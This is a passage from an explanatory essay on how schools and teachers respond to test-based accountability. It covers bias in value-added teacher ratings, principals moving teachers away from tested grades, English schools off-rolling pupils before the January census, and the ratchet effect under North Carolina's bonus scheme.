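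Earlier work had made sorting look rarer. One popular method compares the average spread of scores within classrooms with the spread expected under random sorting and under perfect sorting. It gave a result close to random in Chicago, and does in this state too, because it averages the schools that sort with those that don't. The same grade in the same school also switched between "grouping" and "not grouping" from one year to the next in more than a third of cases.

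Once children are grouped, someone has to decide which teacher gets which group. In sixth grade, teachers with high past value-added got the stronger pupils in 26% of cases and the weaker ones in 13%. This evidence is somewhat circular, because it measures teachers with the scores whose accuracy is in doubt. A simpler check is whether a teacher who had a strong class last year tends to get strong pupils again. This happened in about half of the sixth-grade cases and somewhat more than a fifth of those in fourth and fifth grade. The repetition matters a good deal for the proposal, discussed below, to average the error away over several years.

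### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

A model can in principle correct for sorting by earlier scores, since those scores are in the data. It is harder to correct for sorting based on other things, such as a principal's knowledge of which children make trouble together or some parents' lobbying for a particular teacher. In 2010 Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, published a test for sorting that a model has failed to account for. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what a child learned in fourth grade, so if a model estimates that fifth-grade teachers have "effects" on fourth-grade gains, it is picking up differences between the children in their classrooms.

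He applied the test to about 60,000 North Carolina pupils who were in fifth grade in 2001, comparing teachers within the same school. *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) reprints the results. The figures below are standard deviations of teachers' apparent effects, adjusted for sampling noise and expressed as fractions of the standard deviation of pupils' scores.

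| Apparent effect of fifth-grade teachers on | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-grade gains | 0.149 | 0.113 |
| Fourth-grade gains | 0.077 | 0.084 |

The impossible effects were half as large as the supposedly real ones in mathematics and three-quarters as large in reading. Kinsler rebuilt the sample from the same records and got almost identical numbers.

Fourth-grade gains tend to reverse in fifth grade. According to Rothstein, a child whose fourth-grade gain is one standard deviation above average can expect a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average. A teacher who inherits a class after an unusually good year will therefore look bad through no fault of her own, while one who inherits a class after a bad year benefits, whether bad luck or someone's deliberate action lowered the scores.

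To address this, some models include a separate constant for each pupil, known as a student fixed effect. The model then compares a pupil's progress this year with the same pupil's progress in other years, which removes the effect of permanent traits, such as ability or helpful parents. It doesn't remove the bias that arises when schools assign pupils based on recent events, for instance by moving a pupil who has just had a terrible year to a gentler teacher. Rothstein devised a version of his test for these models, and they failed it too.

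### Can the test fail when nothing is wrong?

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, show with algebra and simulations that the test can indicate bias even when the estimated teacher effects are unbiased. Suppose all the children in a grade scored 50 at the end of third grade. At the end of fourth grade, half score 64 and half score 56, and the principal puts those who scored 64 in Ms Adams's fifth-grade class and the rest in Mr Brown's. Adams appears to have raised fourth-grade gains by 8 points before she met the children. But a lagged-score model compares her pupils with other children who scored 64. The comparison is fair if the principal used only the fourth-grade score to assign children and the model has the right relationship between one year's score and the next.

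Value-added estimates are biased when a pupil's teacher is linked to the part of this year's score that the controls can't explain. Rothstein tests for a link between the teacher and an earlier year's results. The two links often occur together, but Goldhaber and Chaplin show that either can occur without the other.

This defence works well for the lagged-score model but poorly for the gain-score model, which would penalize Adams by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points with λ at 0.7. Even for the lagged-score model, the defence requires last year's score to capture everything relevant about how well prepared a child is. Koedel and Betts doubt that it does in *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?* (2009). If last year's score did capture everything relevant, also knowing who taught the child last year should add little to the model's prediction. Rothstein found that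 it adds a lot, and Koedel and Betts found the same in San Diego.

Kinsler raises a more technical problem with the version of the test for models with student fixed effects. It relies on statistical theory for large samples, but each teacher in the data has only a handful of pupils. He simulated schools with ten pupils per teacher that sorted children purely on permanent ability, which a fixed-effects model handles correctly. A sound test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. Rothstein's did so in 78% to 100% of the simulated data sets, depending on the settings, and Kinsler's replacement did so in 2% to 8%. The replacement also detected heavy sorting on last year's surprises in every simulated case, though it usually missed mild sorting of that kind.

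In the North Carolina data, the new test still rejected the assumption that schools sort pupils only on permanent traits (p < 0.001 in mathematics and p = 0.003 in reading). The standard fixed-effects model also assumes that whatever a teacher adds to a pupil's score is permanent, although several studies find that it fades quickly. When Kinsler instead let 35% of the effect persist from each year to the next, the p-values rose to 0.87 and 0.99, so the test no longer gave evidence of harmful sorting.

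I would not read too much into that, because it depends on the further assumption that scores are equally noisy for all pupils.

Methods that drop this assumption still reject the model decisively. Kinsler distrusts them because they too produce false rejections in small samples. That concern is fair, but it means the North Carolina result depends on a choice of method that the data can't settle.

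### Averaging over several years

Koedel and Betts accept that the sorting is real and ask whether it lasts. They first repeated Rothstein's test on one cohort of San Diego fourth-graders. The apparent effects of next year's teachers, who could not have influenced the current year's scores, were 63% as large as the effects of current teachers. This was slightly worse than the 51% in Rothstein's most comparable estimate.

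They then split a teacher's estimated effect for one year into her true effect, the quality of the school, an error from sorting that recurs every year, an error from sorting that changes from year to year, and noise. More years of data will average out the sorting error if a principal gives the most difficult children to a different teacher each September, but not if the same teacher always gets them.

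In San Diego, much of the error did change from year to year. Koedel and Betts measured how much each fifth-grade teacher's incoming class had gained the year before. For the same teacher, these gains had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.36 from one year to the next. So they reran the test with richer models, using only future teachers who had taught in every year of the data. In the model with student fixed effects, which covered three cohorts, future teachers' impossible effects on earlier gains vanished once Koedel and Betts allowed for sampling noise.

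This is encouraging, but with large qualifications. Sorting by earlier scores in San Diego was fairly mild. Rothstein reports that in North Carolina the year-to-year independence that averaging relies on does not hold even approximately, and the sixth-grade teachers in Dieterle and colleagues' data who kept getting strong classes are further evidence against it. Averaging also takes time, and a school often has to decide whether to keep a new teacher after a year or two, when Koedel and Betts think the scores may be too unreliable to use. They also doubt that their result would carry over to statewide accountability systems.

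### Random classes and teachers who move

All of these tests look for signs of sorting and infer bias from them. A more direct test checks whether a teacher's past value-added correctly predicts the results of a class assigned to that teacher at random. Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger ran such an experiment in 2008. According to Goldhaber and Chaplin's summary, some value-added models gave estimates similar to the experimental ones. This is probably the best evidence in the models' favour. But such an experiment can include only schools willing to give up control of their class lists, and these may not be the schools that sort the most.

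Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2011), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, found a way to run a similar check on a whole city without an experiment, using teachers who change schools or grades. Suppose a grade has four teachers, and one with a predicted effect of −0.1 is replaced by one with a predicted effect of +0.1. The average prediction for the grade rises by 0.05. If the predictions are right, the next cohort's average score should also rise by 0.05. A rise of only 0.04 would mean that a fifth of the predicted difference was not real. The economists call this fraction forecast bias, and it equals one minus the slope of the line that relates changes in scores to changes in predictions.

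The design compares whole grades, so it doesn't matter how the school divides the children among classrooms. But it requires that the children in a grade don't get stronger or weaker at the same time as the teaching staff changes.

In the version published in 2014, the slope for New York City was 0.957, with a standard error of 0.034. The estimated forecast bias was therefore about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Rothstein (2017) repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got a slope of 1.030. He calls the agreement between two such different places remarkable.

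Then he ran a placebo test like the one from 2010. He replaced the children's end-of-year scores with their scores from the year before, when the arriving teachers had not yet taught them. The slope should have been zero, but it was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.021. Grades that gained better teachers were also getting better-prepared children. Chetty and his co-authors confirmed this in New York, as did Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger in Los Angeles.

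The slope fell once Rothstein adjusted for the children's preparation. Using gains in place of final scores gave 0.889, and no version with such controls exceeded 0.93. His preferred estimates are around 0.85, which implies a forecast bias of about 15%. This is far from the worst case in his earlier simulations, which had suggested that the slope could lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1.

### What the two sides still dispute

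Researchers agree on the slope of 0.144 but disagree about its cause. Chetty and his colleagues, and the Los Angeles team, suggested that it might be mechanical, because the same test scores can enter both the predictions and the measure of children's preparation. Rothstein responded by predicting children's results from characteristics such as race and free-lunch status rather than test scores, and the slope was still not zero.

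His own explanation is mostly about missing data. The New York analysis left out classrooms whose teachers had no value-added prediction from other years, and those classrooms are not a random selection. When he put them back, with an assumed value for each missing prediction, the slope was 0.904 even before any adjustment for preparation. The three economists reply that the cleanest test is to look only at schools with no missing data, and that these show no evidence of forecast bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles. But the estimates from those schools are much less precise. His method also has a weakness, because nobody can check the values he assumed.

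Even an agreed slope would leave open how wrong individual scores are. Write b for the error in a teacher's baseline that recurs every year, counted as positive when it flatters her. With plenty of data, the prediction for a teacher approaches τ + b, and the slope is

[V(τ) + C] / [V(τ) + V(b) + 2C],

where C is the covariance between teachers' true effects and their errors. If the two are unrelated, C is zero, and a slope of 0.85 means that the errors have about 18% as much variance as the true effects. But suppose better teachers tend to get children who are harder to teach than their records suggest, so that the correlation is −0.3, as one study estimates. The same slope then implies about 32%. A correlation of −0.3 is even compatible with a slope of exactly 1 when the errors have 9% of the variance of the true effects. In that case the predictions are right on average and still unfair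 to particular teachers.

Rothstein's own estimates range from 10% to 35%. He estimates that even in a best-case scenario, this kind of bias would misclassify around a quarter of teachers. An error of that size is tolerable for a researcher who wants to know whether teachers differ, but a teacher who always gets the children with behavioural problems could lose her job because of it.

Researchers also disagree about teachers' effects on adult outcomes. Chetty and his co-authors found that pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Rothstein reproduced the pattern for the longer-run outcomes available in North Carolina, but when he controlled for observed differences between the teachers' pupils, the effects shrank by 33% to 80%, depending on the outcome.

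### Value-added scores in decisions about teachers

States adopted these scores before researchers had settled the argument. Race to the Top, a federal grant competition that began in 2009, encouraged many states to include test-based measures in teacher evaluations. Federal pressure eased after 2015, when the Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind and left teacher evaluation largely to the states.

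States and districts also don't use the models that did best in the research. Chetty and his co-authors controlled for the average characteristics of each classroom and school as well as those of each pupil, and Rothstein notes that official models generally have fewer controls. A finding that the New York model has little bias is therefore weak support for using a simpler model elsewhere. Koedel and Betts recommend running a test like Rothstein's on each new model and data set, which seems sensible as long as nobody treats the result as proof that a model is or isn't biased.

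Attaching stakes to value-added scores may change the size of the error. When Koedel and Betts did their study, San Diego neither paid teachers for results nor used value-added to evaluate them, so principals had no reason to assign pupils with the scores in mind. Rothstein expects that to change once rewards depend on value-added, with principals giving favoured teachers the pupils whose baselines are too low and disfavoured teachers the rest.

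## Have schools sorted students or staff to raise their scores?

Rothstein predicts that principals will steer pupils to particular teachers once rewards depend on value-added. This is hard to check, because a school that games its scores can end up with the same class lists as one that doesn't. A principal might give Ms Adams the calmer children to improve her rating, because some of their parents asked for her, or because she had the difficult class last year.

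### What gaming would look like

Non-random assignment is therefore weak evidence of gaming on its own. If schools are gaming the scores, the pattern should appear or grow when the scores start to matter and be weaker where they don't, such as in grades without tests. It should be stronger where the people who make the assignments also gain from them. It should also favour pupils whose baseline is too low, such as a child who was ill on the day of last year's test, rather than simply pupils with high earlier scores.

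Moving pupils between tested classrooms can reward or punish a teacher, but it does little to raise the whole school's score. Suppose a principal moves a boy who will beat his predicted score by ten points from Mr Brown's class to Ms Adams's. Ms Adams's score rises, Mr Brown's falls, and if they teach equally well, the school's total stays the same. A principal who wants to raise the school's score would do better to put the strongest teachers in the tested grades, or to keep pupils who will fall short of their predictions from being counted. Most of the good evidence concerns those two practices.

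### Who decides which class a child joins

Paufler and Amrein-Beardsley (2014), in *The Random Assignment of Students Into Elementary Classrooms*, surveyed Arizona schools about how they place pupils in grades 3 to 6. The overwhelming majority did not place pupils at random, and administrators, teachers and parents all had a large say. The finding is not evidence of motive, because a school that wanted only to separate two boys who fight would also count as non-random.

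*Creating Classes* (Brooks, Domina and colleagues, 2025) is newer and gives a better idea of the motives. It covers about 387,000 fifth-graders in 892 North Carolina elementary schools between 2011–12 and 2018–19. Schools spread children evenly across classrooms by race and family income, but some grouped them by earlier test scores. Grouping was more common in large schools, schools with many highly experienced teachers, and schools where parents had a lot of influence. The more effective and experienced teachers also tended to have the classes with higher earlier scores.

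These are only correlations, and the sample leaves out small schools. But pressure from parents and senior teachers could explain them at least as well as principals protecting a score. Brooks and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced teachers often preferred high-achieving pupils, and some principals put children with similar special needs in one class so that a suitably qualified teacher could teach them. Some grouping may not be deliberate. St. John, in a University of Washington dissertation, found that educators tried to balance achievement across classrooms but only some succeeded, mostly those who used their data in a more structured way.

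### When a newspaper published the ratings

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Los Angeles, where in August 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* published value-added ratings for teachers of grades three to five. The newspaper had commissioned the ratings from an economist, and the school district had never calculated such scores. The newspaper left out anyone who had taught fewer than 60 pupils with usable test results, a cut-off that teachers could not have known about beforehand. Teachers just above and just below the cut-off should therefore have been much alike, except that parents and principals could look up ratings only for those above it.

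Bergman and Hill (2015), in *The Effects of Making Performance Information Public*, compared the two groups. Publication sent stronger pupils to teachers with higher value-added, though it did not change the average strength of a teacher's incoming class. For each additional standard deviation of value-added, publication gave a teacher new pupils whose earlier scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.18 higher in English. The same comparison for the year before publication found no such effect. The effect seems to have come from teachers who outscored their colleagues in the same grade at the same school, which makes sense if someone was choosing between classrooms within a grade.

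Who that somebody was, the data can't show. Parents may have lobbied, or principals may have moved the children without hearing from any parent.

Another economist, Pope, studied the same episode and did not see higher-scoring pupils move towards higher-rated teachers, according to Chalkbeat's *Eight years ago, the L.A. Times published teachers' ratings* (2018). His paper, *The effect of teacher ratings on teacher performance* (2019), compared the same teachers before and after publication and found that pupils of low-rated teachers did better afterwards. Jonah Rockoff, one of Chetty's co-authors, told Chalkbeat that he found both studies credible. They could both be right, since Bergman and Hill's estimate applies to teachers near the cut-off, who had taught only two or three classes' worth of pupils in the tested years.

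Even if Bergman and Hill are right, their finding does not amount to gaming. Publishing the ratings embarrassed teachers but did not set their pay. The pupils who moved had high earlier scores, but the model accounts for those, so these pupils would improve a teacher's next rating only if they were also stronger in ways the records missed.

Nobody appears to have published the test that would settle Rothstein's prediction. It would require information that principals have and the model leaves out, such as children's disciplinary records. A researcher could then check whether favoured teachers began to get more of the promising children once a state attached consequences to the scores, and whether the change was larger where principals controlled the class lists. There should be plenty of data, because 44 states and Washington, DC, reformed teacher evaluation between 2009 and 2017. For now,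 it is plausible but unproven that schools give particular teachers more of the pupils who are likely to score above the model's predictions.

### Moving the teachers instead

The evidence that schools move teachers is much better. In *Strategic Staffing*, Grissom, Kalogrides and Loeb (2015) followed staff in Miami-Dade County, the fourth-largest US school district, from 2003–04 to 2011–12. Florida tested pupils from third grade up, so kindergarten, first grade and second grade had no immediate effect on an elementary school's rating.

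In a typical year, 13% of teachers in tested posts moved to an untested post at the same school. Teachers whose class average in mathematics was one standard deviation higher were about 8 percentage points more likely to remain in a tested post, and those whose value-added was one standard deviation higher were about 5 points more likely. Among elementary teachers who stayed at their school but left the tested grades, 63% went to second grade.

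Transfers up from the early grades are stronger evidence than transfers down. With each extra standard deviation of value-added, teachers of grades three to five were 2.8 percentage points less likely to move down to the early grades, while early-grade teachers were 2.6 points more likely to move up. Principals would not produce this pattern by simply shuffling weak teachers around, or by leaving strong teachers wherever they were doing well.

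The pattern was also stronger where principals had more power. Grissom and colleagues asked teachers to rate, from 0 to 4, how much influence various people had over class assignments. Where teachers rated the principal's influence 0, a teacher with value-added one standard deviation higher was about 4 percentage points more likely to stay in a tested post. Where they rated it 4, the difference was about 7 points. The link between class averages and staying was weaker where parents and students had more say. The measure is rough because the question was about placing children, not staff, and only 38% of teachers responded to the survey.

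It is unclear whether schools under more pressure did more of this. An early conference abstract by Grissom and colleagues reported a stronger pattern in high-performing schools, but the 2015 paper found no clear link with a school's official grade. *How School Accountability Systems Create Incentives for Principals to Assign Weaker Teachers*, a later summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, describes a stronger pattern in schools graded F. The 2015 figures give some support for that, but only among teachers who stayed at the same school. A North Carolina study by Fuller and Ladd, which Grissom and colleagues cite, offers better evidence that stakes matter. It found that No Child Left Behind pushed schools to move better-qualified early-grade teachers to higher grades and less-qualified teachers to lower ones.

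New America's *New Study on Staffing in Early Grade Classrooms* (2017) describes the think tank's earlier research, in which some principals acknowledged moving less effective teachers into untested grades to raise scores in higher grades. Others said the practice was short-sighted and in decline, though some still described second grade as a "dumping ground".

Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that schools assign staff with the tests in mind, at least in Florida, whose accountability system was among the strictest in the country. The practice isn't fraud, since older children do get better teachers and their results rise because of it. But it harms younger children, whose results the state doesn't count.

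Grissom and colleagues estimated that loss with a low-stakes test that Miami-Dade gives in the early grades. The table compares pupils of three kinds of teacher with pupils whose teachers had stayed in the same grade. All figures are in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

| Teacher in the early grades | Mathematics gain that year | Reading gain that year | Third-grade mathematics | Third-grade reading |
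|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had just moved down from grades 3–5 | −0.072 | −0.062 | −0.023 | −0.033 |
| Had just moved from another early grade | −0.050 | −0.051 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Was in her first year of teaching | −0.097 | −0.045 | −0.036 | −0.034 |

The first two columns of results cover pupils in first and second grade. The last two show the third-grade scores of pupils who had such a teacher in second grade.

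Much of the loss seems to come from teaching an unfamiliar grade, since teachers who had switched between early grades did almost as badly. Teachers moved down from a tested grade did worse by a further 0.022 in mathematics, which is statistically significant, and 0.011 in reading, which is not. By third grade the two groups were no longer clearly different. The harm is therefore modest, and only part of it comes from sending weaker teachers.

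A weak second-grade teacher can also lower the baseline that a school faces later. Suppose she leaves a child d points lower on the third-grade test, which serves as the earlier score for fourth grade. The fourth-grade baseline then falls by λd, where λ is the share of a lead that the model expects to last. The child's actual fourth-grade score falls by ρd, where ρ is the share of this particular loss that really lasts. The improvement score therefore changes by

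λd − ρd = (λ − ρ)d.

If the loss fades faster than the model assumes, the fourth-grade teacher gets credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. With d at 0.03, λ at 0.7 and ρ at 0.35, that credit is about 0.01 standard deviations. It seems unlikely that any principal plans for this. Florida's formula counted how many pupils met its standards as well as how many made gains, so a weaker third grade also hurt the school directly. Grissom and colleagues quote a principal from earlier interviews who argued that a school with strong teachers in the first years would be fine later.

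### Taking pupils out of the count

A school can also raise its average by changing who is in it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from two Florida studies that Grissom and colleagues review. David Figlio looked at incidents for which a school had suspended more than one pupil. Schools tended to punish the lower-scoring pupil more harshly, and the gap widened during the testing period, but only in tested grades. That timing is hard to explain on educational grounds. Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that after the state introduced its tests, schools reclassified more low-income and low-scoring pupils as disabled, which took their scores out of the formula. This happened mostly in low-income schools close to failing the standard.

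In England, a coding rule gave primary schools a reason to want some children to do worse. James Pembroke, a school data consultant, described it in *Progress loophole widens* (Tes, 2017). Pupils at 11 who were working below the level of the national tests usually received a nominal score between 70 and 79, which nearly always produced a negative progress score, and often a very large one. One such score was −16.6, which would lower the average of a class of 30 to about −0.55 if the other pupils averaged zero. But a pupil who took the reading or mathematics test and got too few marks for a score on the scale was left out of the progress measure. A pupil who just reached the minimum score of 80 was included and lowered the average considerably, so the school would have done better if that pupil had got a few marks fewer.

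The Department for Education later assigned nominal scores to those children who had dropped out this way and whose teachers had judged them below the level of the test. Pembroke shows that the incentive existed, but he gives no count of schools that acted on it, so his argument is not evidence that any did.

### Leaving the roll before the January census

The better-known English practice is off-rolling. Tes' *Need to know* explains that Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, uses the term for removing a pupil without a formal permanent exclusion, or encouraging a parent to remove them, mainly for the school's benefit. Secondary schools have a motive to do this because performance measures cover only the pupils on the roll in January of Year 11, a few months before most pupils take their GCSE exams at 16.

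Progress 8 somewhat weakens the motive to remove pupils who did badly at 11, since their predicted results are lower. A school still gains by losing pupils who will fall short of their predictions. Suppose a school has 150 pupils and a score of zero, and five pupils are heading for results three grades per subject below their predictions. Without those five, the school's score would be 15/145, or about +0.10.

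FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses official school records, followed the 609,000 pupils who were in Year 7, the first year of secondary school, in January 2020. By 2024, 46,000 of them had left mainstream state schools, and the group could find no destination for 24,000 of those. Disadvantaged pupils were twice as likely as others to change schools or leave the mainstream sector.

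Leavers also tend to do badly. In an earlier analysis by Education Datalab, 63% of pupils who stayed at their school got five good GCSEs including English and mathematics, compared with 25% of those who left. Among leavers who ended up in alternative provision, which takes pupils outside ordinary schools, the figure was 2%. This doesn't prove that anyone pushed the leavers out, because a family crisis can cause both a move and poor results. FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2019, part two* (2019) warns against treating departures from the state system as off-rolling, and notes that a school can also off-roll a pupil into another state school.

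Ofsted has tried to find suspicious cases with a statistical model, described in its *Off-rolling* (2018), that identifies schools losing unusually many pupils between Years 10 and 11, given their pupils' earlier results, special needs, gender and eligibility for free meals. Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2019) reports that in the following year's data, more than 20,000 pupils left between Years 10 and 11. The model flagged about 340 schools with exceptional numbers of leavers for two years running. These schools made up 11% of secondary schools but accounted for 22% of the leavers, or roughly 4,400 pupils. At the average rate they would have lost about half as many, so some 2,200 departures look excessive. This figure is crude, because some of those moves will have been innocent and the model would never flag schools that off-roll one or two pupils a year.

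Inspectors visited about 100 schools with high levels of pupil movement between September 2018 and June 2019. Only five of the published reports refer directly to off-rolling. At other schools, inspectors heard about families moving away or a new engineering school nearby. Five is probably an underestimate, because a headteacher who has talked a mother into home education can say that it was her choice. In research for Ofsted, YouGov (2019) found that teachers were unsure exactly what counts as off-rolling, although many readily described it as a way to manipulate results.

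The timing of departures is mixed evidence that schools remove pupils to raise their scores. Departures peaked between Years 9 and 10, when pupils start their GCSE courses, rather than in the last year before the exams. But half of those who left between Years 10 and 11 went somewhere Ofsted could not trace, compared with 29% a year earlier. Uttley's *Why are schools 'off-rolling' pupils* cites a report by the Centre for Social Justice, a think tank, which found sharp spikes in moves from mainstream schools to pupil referral units shortly before the January census. The report concludes that some schools are removing low attainers who could damage their results. If schools were gaming their scores, we should see a spike just before the count. The practice almost certainly exists, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how many pupils it affects.

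Counting the pupils who left would make little difference to most schools' scores. FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) recalculated Progress 8 for 3,134 schools using everyone who had started Year 7, which is close to a fixed list. It counted pupils without recorded results as having achieved nothing. More than 2,100 schools' scores moved by no more than 0.1. Ten schools dropped by at least half a grade per subject, while 22 rose by at least that much, presumably because they had taken in pupils who then did badly. Emigration can also cause a drop, so a large change is a reason to investigate a school but doesn't prove that it sorted its pupils.

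The researchers also tried weighting each pupil by the number of terms spent at the school, which changed the scores of 77% of schools by no more than 0.1. This rule penalizes a school less when its pupils emigrate, but the school could still reduce the weight given to a struggling pupil by removing him early.

The government has so far chosen to monitor schools rather than change the formula. The Department for Education's white paper, *Every child achieving and thriving* (2026), promises closer scrutiny of pupil movements. Schools Week's *Schools white paper* describes a new internal dashboard to flag schools whose figures suggest off-rolling, and Schools Week's *Off-rolling curbs welcomed but warnings over gaps in data* reports that schools found to be off-rolling will probably get an "urgent improvement" grade for leadership.

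For the 2026 results, the Department for Education's *Pupils included in KS4 performance data* still applies the census rule, counting state-school pupils who were on the Year 11 roll on 15 January. There is no Progress 8 that year, and the remaining attainment measures don't subtract a baseline, so a school could raise its average by losing any low-scoring pupil before that date, including one who was doing better than expected.

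## Lowering the starting score and holding back effort

Besides removing weak pupils to change who counts towards its score, a school can keep every pupil and lower the number they have to beat. If this year's results set next year's target, the school can hold back effort this year. If its own staff assess children at the start, those staff can give them lower marks than they deserve. Children learn less when a school holds back effort, whereas marking them down may harm only the records.

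### A bonus now and a harder target later

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, observed that almost every system of economic planning uses current performance to help set future targets. A factory manager who beats this year's target gets a bonus now and a harder target next year, so she may produce less than she could, which is known as the ratchet effect. Payments for cutting energy use or emissions can have the same weakness when the baseline is set from past levels.

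Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, sets out a simple version of Weitzman's model. Let yₜ be the result in year t. The target is a share α of the previous year's result, and the agent earns b for each unit above it. Producing y costs the agent C(y) in effort, and a dollar next year is worth δ dollars now. The agent chooses results to maximise

Σ δᵗ [b(yₜ − αyₜ₋₁) − C(yₜ)].

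Each year's result enters this sum twice, as output in its own year and as part of the target in the next. One more unit earns b now and loses αb next year, which the agent values at δαb today. The best choice therefore satisfies

b(1 − δα) = C′(yₜ),

where C′(y) is the cost of producing one more unit. With a fixed target, the condition would be b = C′(yₜ), so the ratchet works like a tax on the bonus at the rate δα. If α is 0.8 and δ is 0.9, the agent behaves as if the bonus were only 28% of its stated size.

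Suppose a manager earns $10 for each tonne above target, and producing y tonnes takes effort she values at y²/2 dollars, so the next tonne takes about y dollars' worth of effort. The scheme lasts two years, and she values both equally. The target is 4 tonnes in the first year and half of the first year's output in the second. In the second year, her output affects no later target, so she produces 10 tonnes. In the first year, each extra tonne earns her $10 but raises the next target by half a tonne, which loses her $5, so she stops at 5 tonnes.

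| First-year output | Bonus minus effort, year 1 | Target in year 2 | Bonus minus effort, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tonnes | −$2.50 | 2.5 tonnes | $25 | $22.50 |
| 10 tonnes | $10 | 5 tonnes | $0 | $10 |

She accepts a small loss in the first year to get the easier target.

With α and δ both equal to 1, the yearly scores add up to the last result minus the starting value, just as the step-by-step progress rewards did earlier. That was harmless for the progress rewards because an agent that had moved closer to its goal stayed closer. But a factory has to make its output again every year, so this rule rewards only the last year's work. Schools are in between, since pupils remember some of what they learned the year before.

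The ratchet effect also depends on whether the agent can move to another employer. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) studied workers who expect an employer to respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. In its laboratory experiments, the ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and almost disappeared with it. Teachers have less chance of finding an employer who offers an easier target when a state formula covers every public school.

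### Why the last grade matters in North Carolina

North Carolina introduced a scheme of this kind in the 1996–97 school year. If a school beat its growth target, the principal and every teacher received $750, or $1,500 if it also beat a target 10% higher. The larger bonus was about 5% of a year's pay for a teacher with 13 years' experience. The state based each grade's target on the same pupils' scores from the year before, so the baseline depended on the school's own results. It estimated the formula's coefficients from 1993 and 1994 data and hardly changed them until 2006.

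Teachers seem to have understood the problem. In a survey Macartney cites about a similar local scheme in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, very few teachers agreed that they could keep meeting ever-higher goals.

Weitzman's version is hard to test because it has no last year. An agent who expects the scheme to go on forever holds back equally every year, which looks the same as responding weakly to a badly designed target. Schools are easier to test because pupils leave them. If pupils at a K-5 school (kindergarten to grade 5) score high in grade 5, they raise the target for the middle school they attend next. A K-8 school keeps its pupils until grade 8 and has to meet the higher targets itself, so it has more reason to hold back in grade 5, even though both schools face the same formula.

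Macartney's model simplifies the state's formula to a target of α times the prior score. It also allows for learning that lasts. An extra point this year raises next year's score by γ and next year's target by α, so the school loses α − γ if the target rises faster than the score. Under a linear bonus, with quadratic effort costs, effort as a share of what it would be without the ratchet is

1 − δ(α − γ)[1 + δγ + (δγ)² + …],

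with one term in the square brackets for each tested grade the pupils still have ahead of them at that school. In the last grade there are no terms, and effort is at 100%. The table uses invented values of 0.7 for α, 0.5 for γ and 1 for δ.

| School | Effort in grade 3 | Effort in grade 4 | Effort in grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-5 | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| K-6 | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| K-8 | 61% | 63% | 65% |

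The model predicts that K-5 schools will do better than K-8 schools in every shared grade, and that their lead will be largest in grade 5.

K-8 schools were mostly rural and had different pupils, so comparing the scores directly would be unfair. Macartney instead compared how much scores rose after the reform in each kind of school (a difference-in-differences estimate). He then subtracted the same estimate for grade 4 to remove anything that affected all grades in one kind of school, which gives a triple difference. The figures below are in points on the state's test scale and come from the version with the most controls.

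| | Rise in K-5 schools | Rise in K-8 schools | K-5 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |
| Grade 4 | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |
| Grade 5 minus grade 4 | | | 0.99 |

A point is worth about 6% of a standard deviation in grade 5. The triple difference favoured K-5 over K-8 schools by 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation, depending on the controls, and K-5 over K-6 schools by 3.9% to 5.6% in the versions with controls. These numbers measure how much further K-5 schools pulled ahead in grade 5 than in grade 4, so they differ from the raw gaps in scores. For comparison, Macartney cites research in which teachers account for 8% to 15% of a standard deviation in scores.

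The K-8 comparison holds up well. The difference grew to between 1.43 and 1.66 points when Macartney kept only schools that had never changed their range of grades, and it shrank when he pretended that the reform had begun in some other year. The K-6 comparison is much weaker. Only 36 K-6 schools kept the same grades throughout, and among those the triple difference was no longer statistically significant. He also could not detect the smaller difference that the model predicts between grades 3 and 4.

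The K-8 result may have another explanation. Once there was a bonus to win, K-5 principals might have pushed their leaving class especially hard for reasons unrelated to later targets, and the triple difference would count that as a ratchet effect. More generally, *The Ratchet Effect*, a later study of managers, shows that some tests in the earlier literature can detect a ratchet where there is none. It would be good to repeat the North Carolina comparison in another state.

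Even if the estimate is right, the ratchet weakened the incentive without reversing it. Grade 5 scores in K-8 schools still rose by more than seven points after the reform, though other factors may have contributed.

### Effort or staffing?

A principal could produce the same pattern by moving the best teachers to the last grade. To separate this from effort, Macartney divided the teachers into those who had changed grades since the reform and those who had not. In schools with a stable range of grades, the triple difference between K-5 and K-8 schools was 1.41 points, and teachers who had not changed grades accounted for 0.71 points. Moving teachers between grades can't explain that half, and some of the other half is presumably effort too, so he concludes that effort accounts for more than half of the total.

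That is an inference, since nobody measured effort. Each half is also imprecise and only significant at the 10% level. Still, the pattern across schools fits. The K-5 lead in grade 5 was 2.06 points in schools with three or fewer classes per grade, compared with 0.53 in larger schools. A principal can coordinate a few teachers more easily than many, whereas a large school offers more scope for moving staff around. (The difference between the two groups of schools is again only significant at the 10% level.)

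Some principals also seem to have moved teachers. Among teachers with up to 12 years' experience who changed grades in 1998, those with above-median results moved up by about a quarter of a grade relative to the rest. Across teachers of all experience levels, there was no clear difference.

### What a lower target would cost

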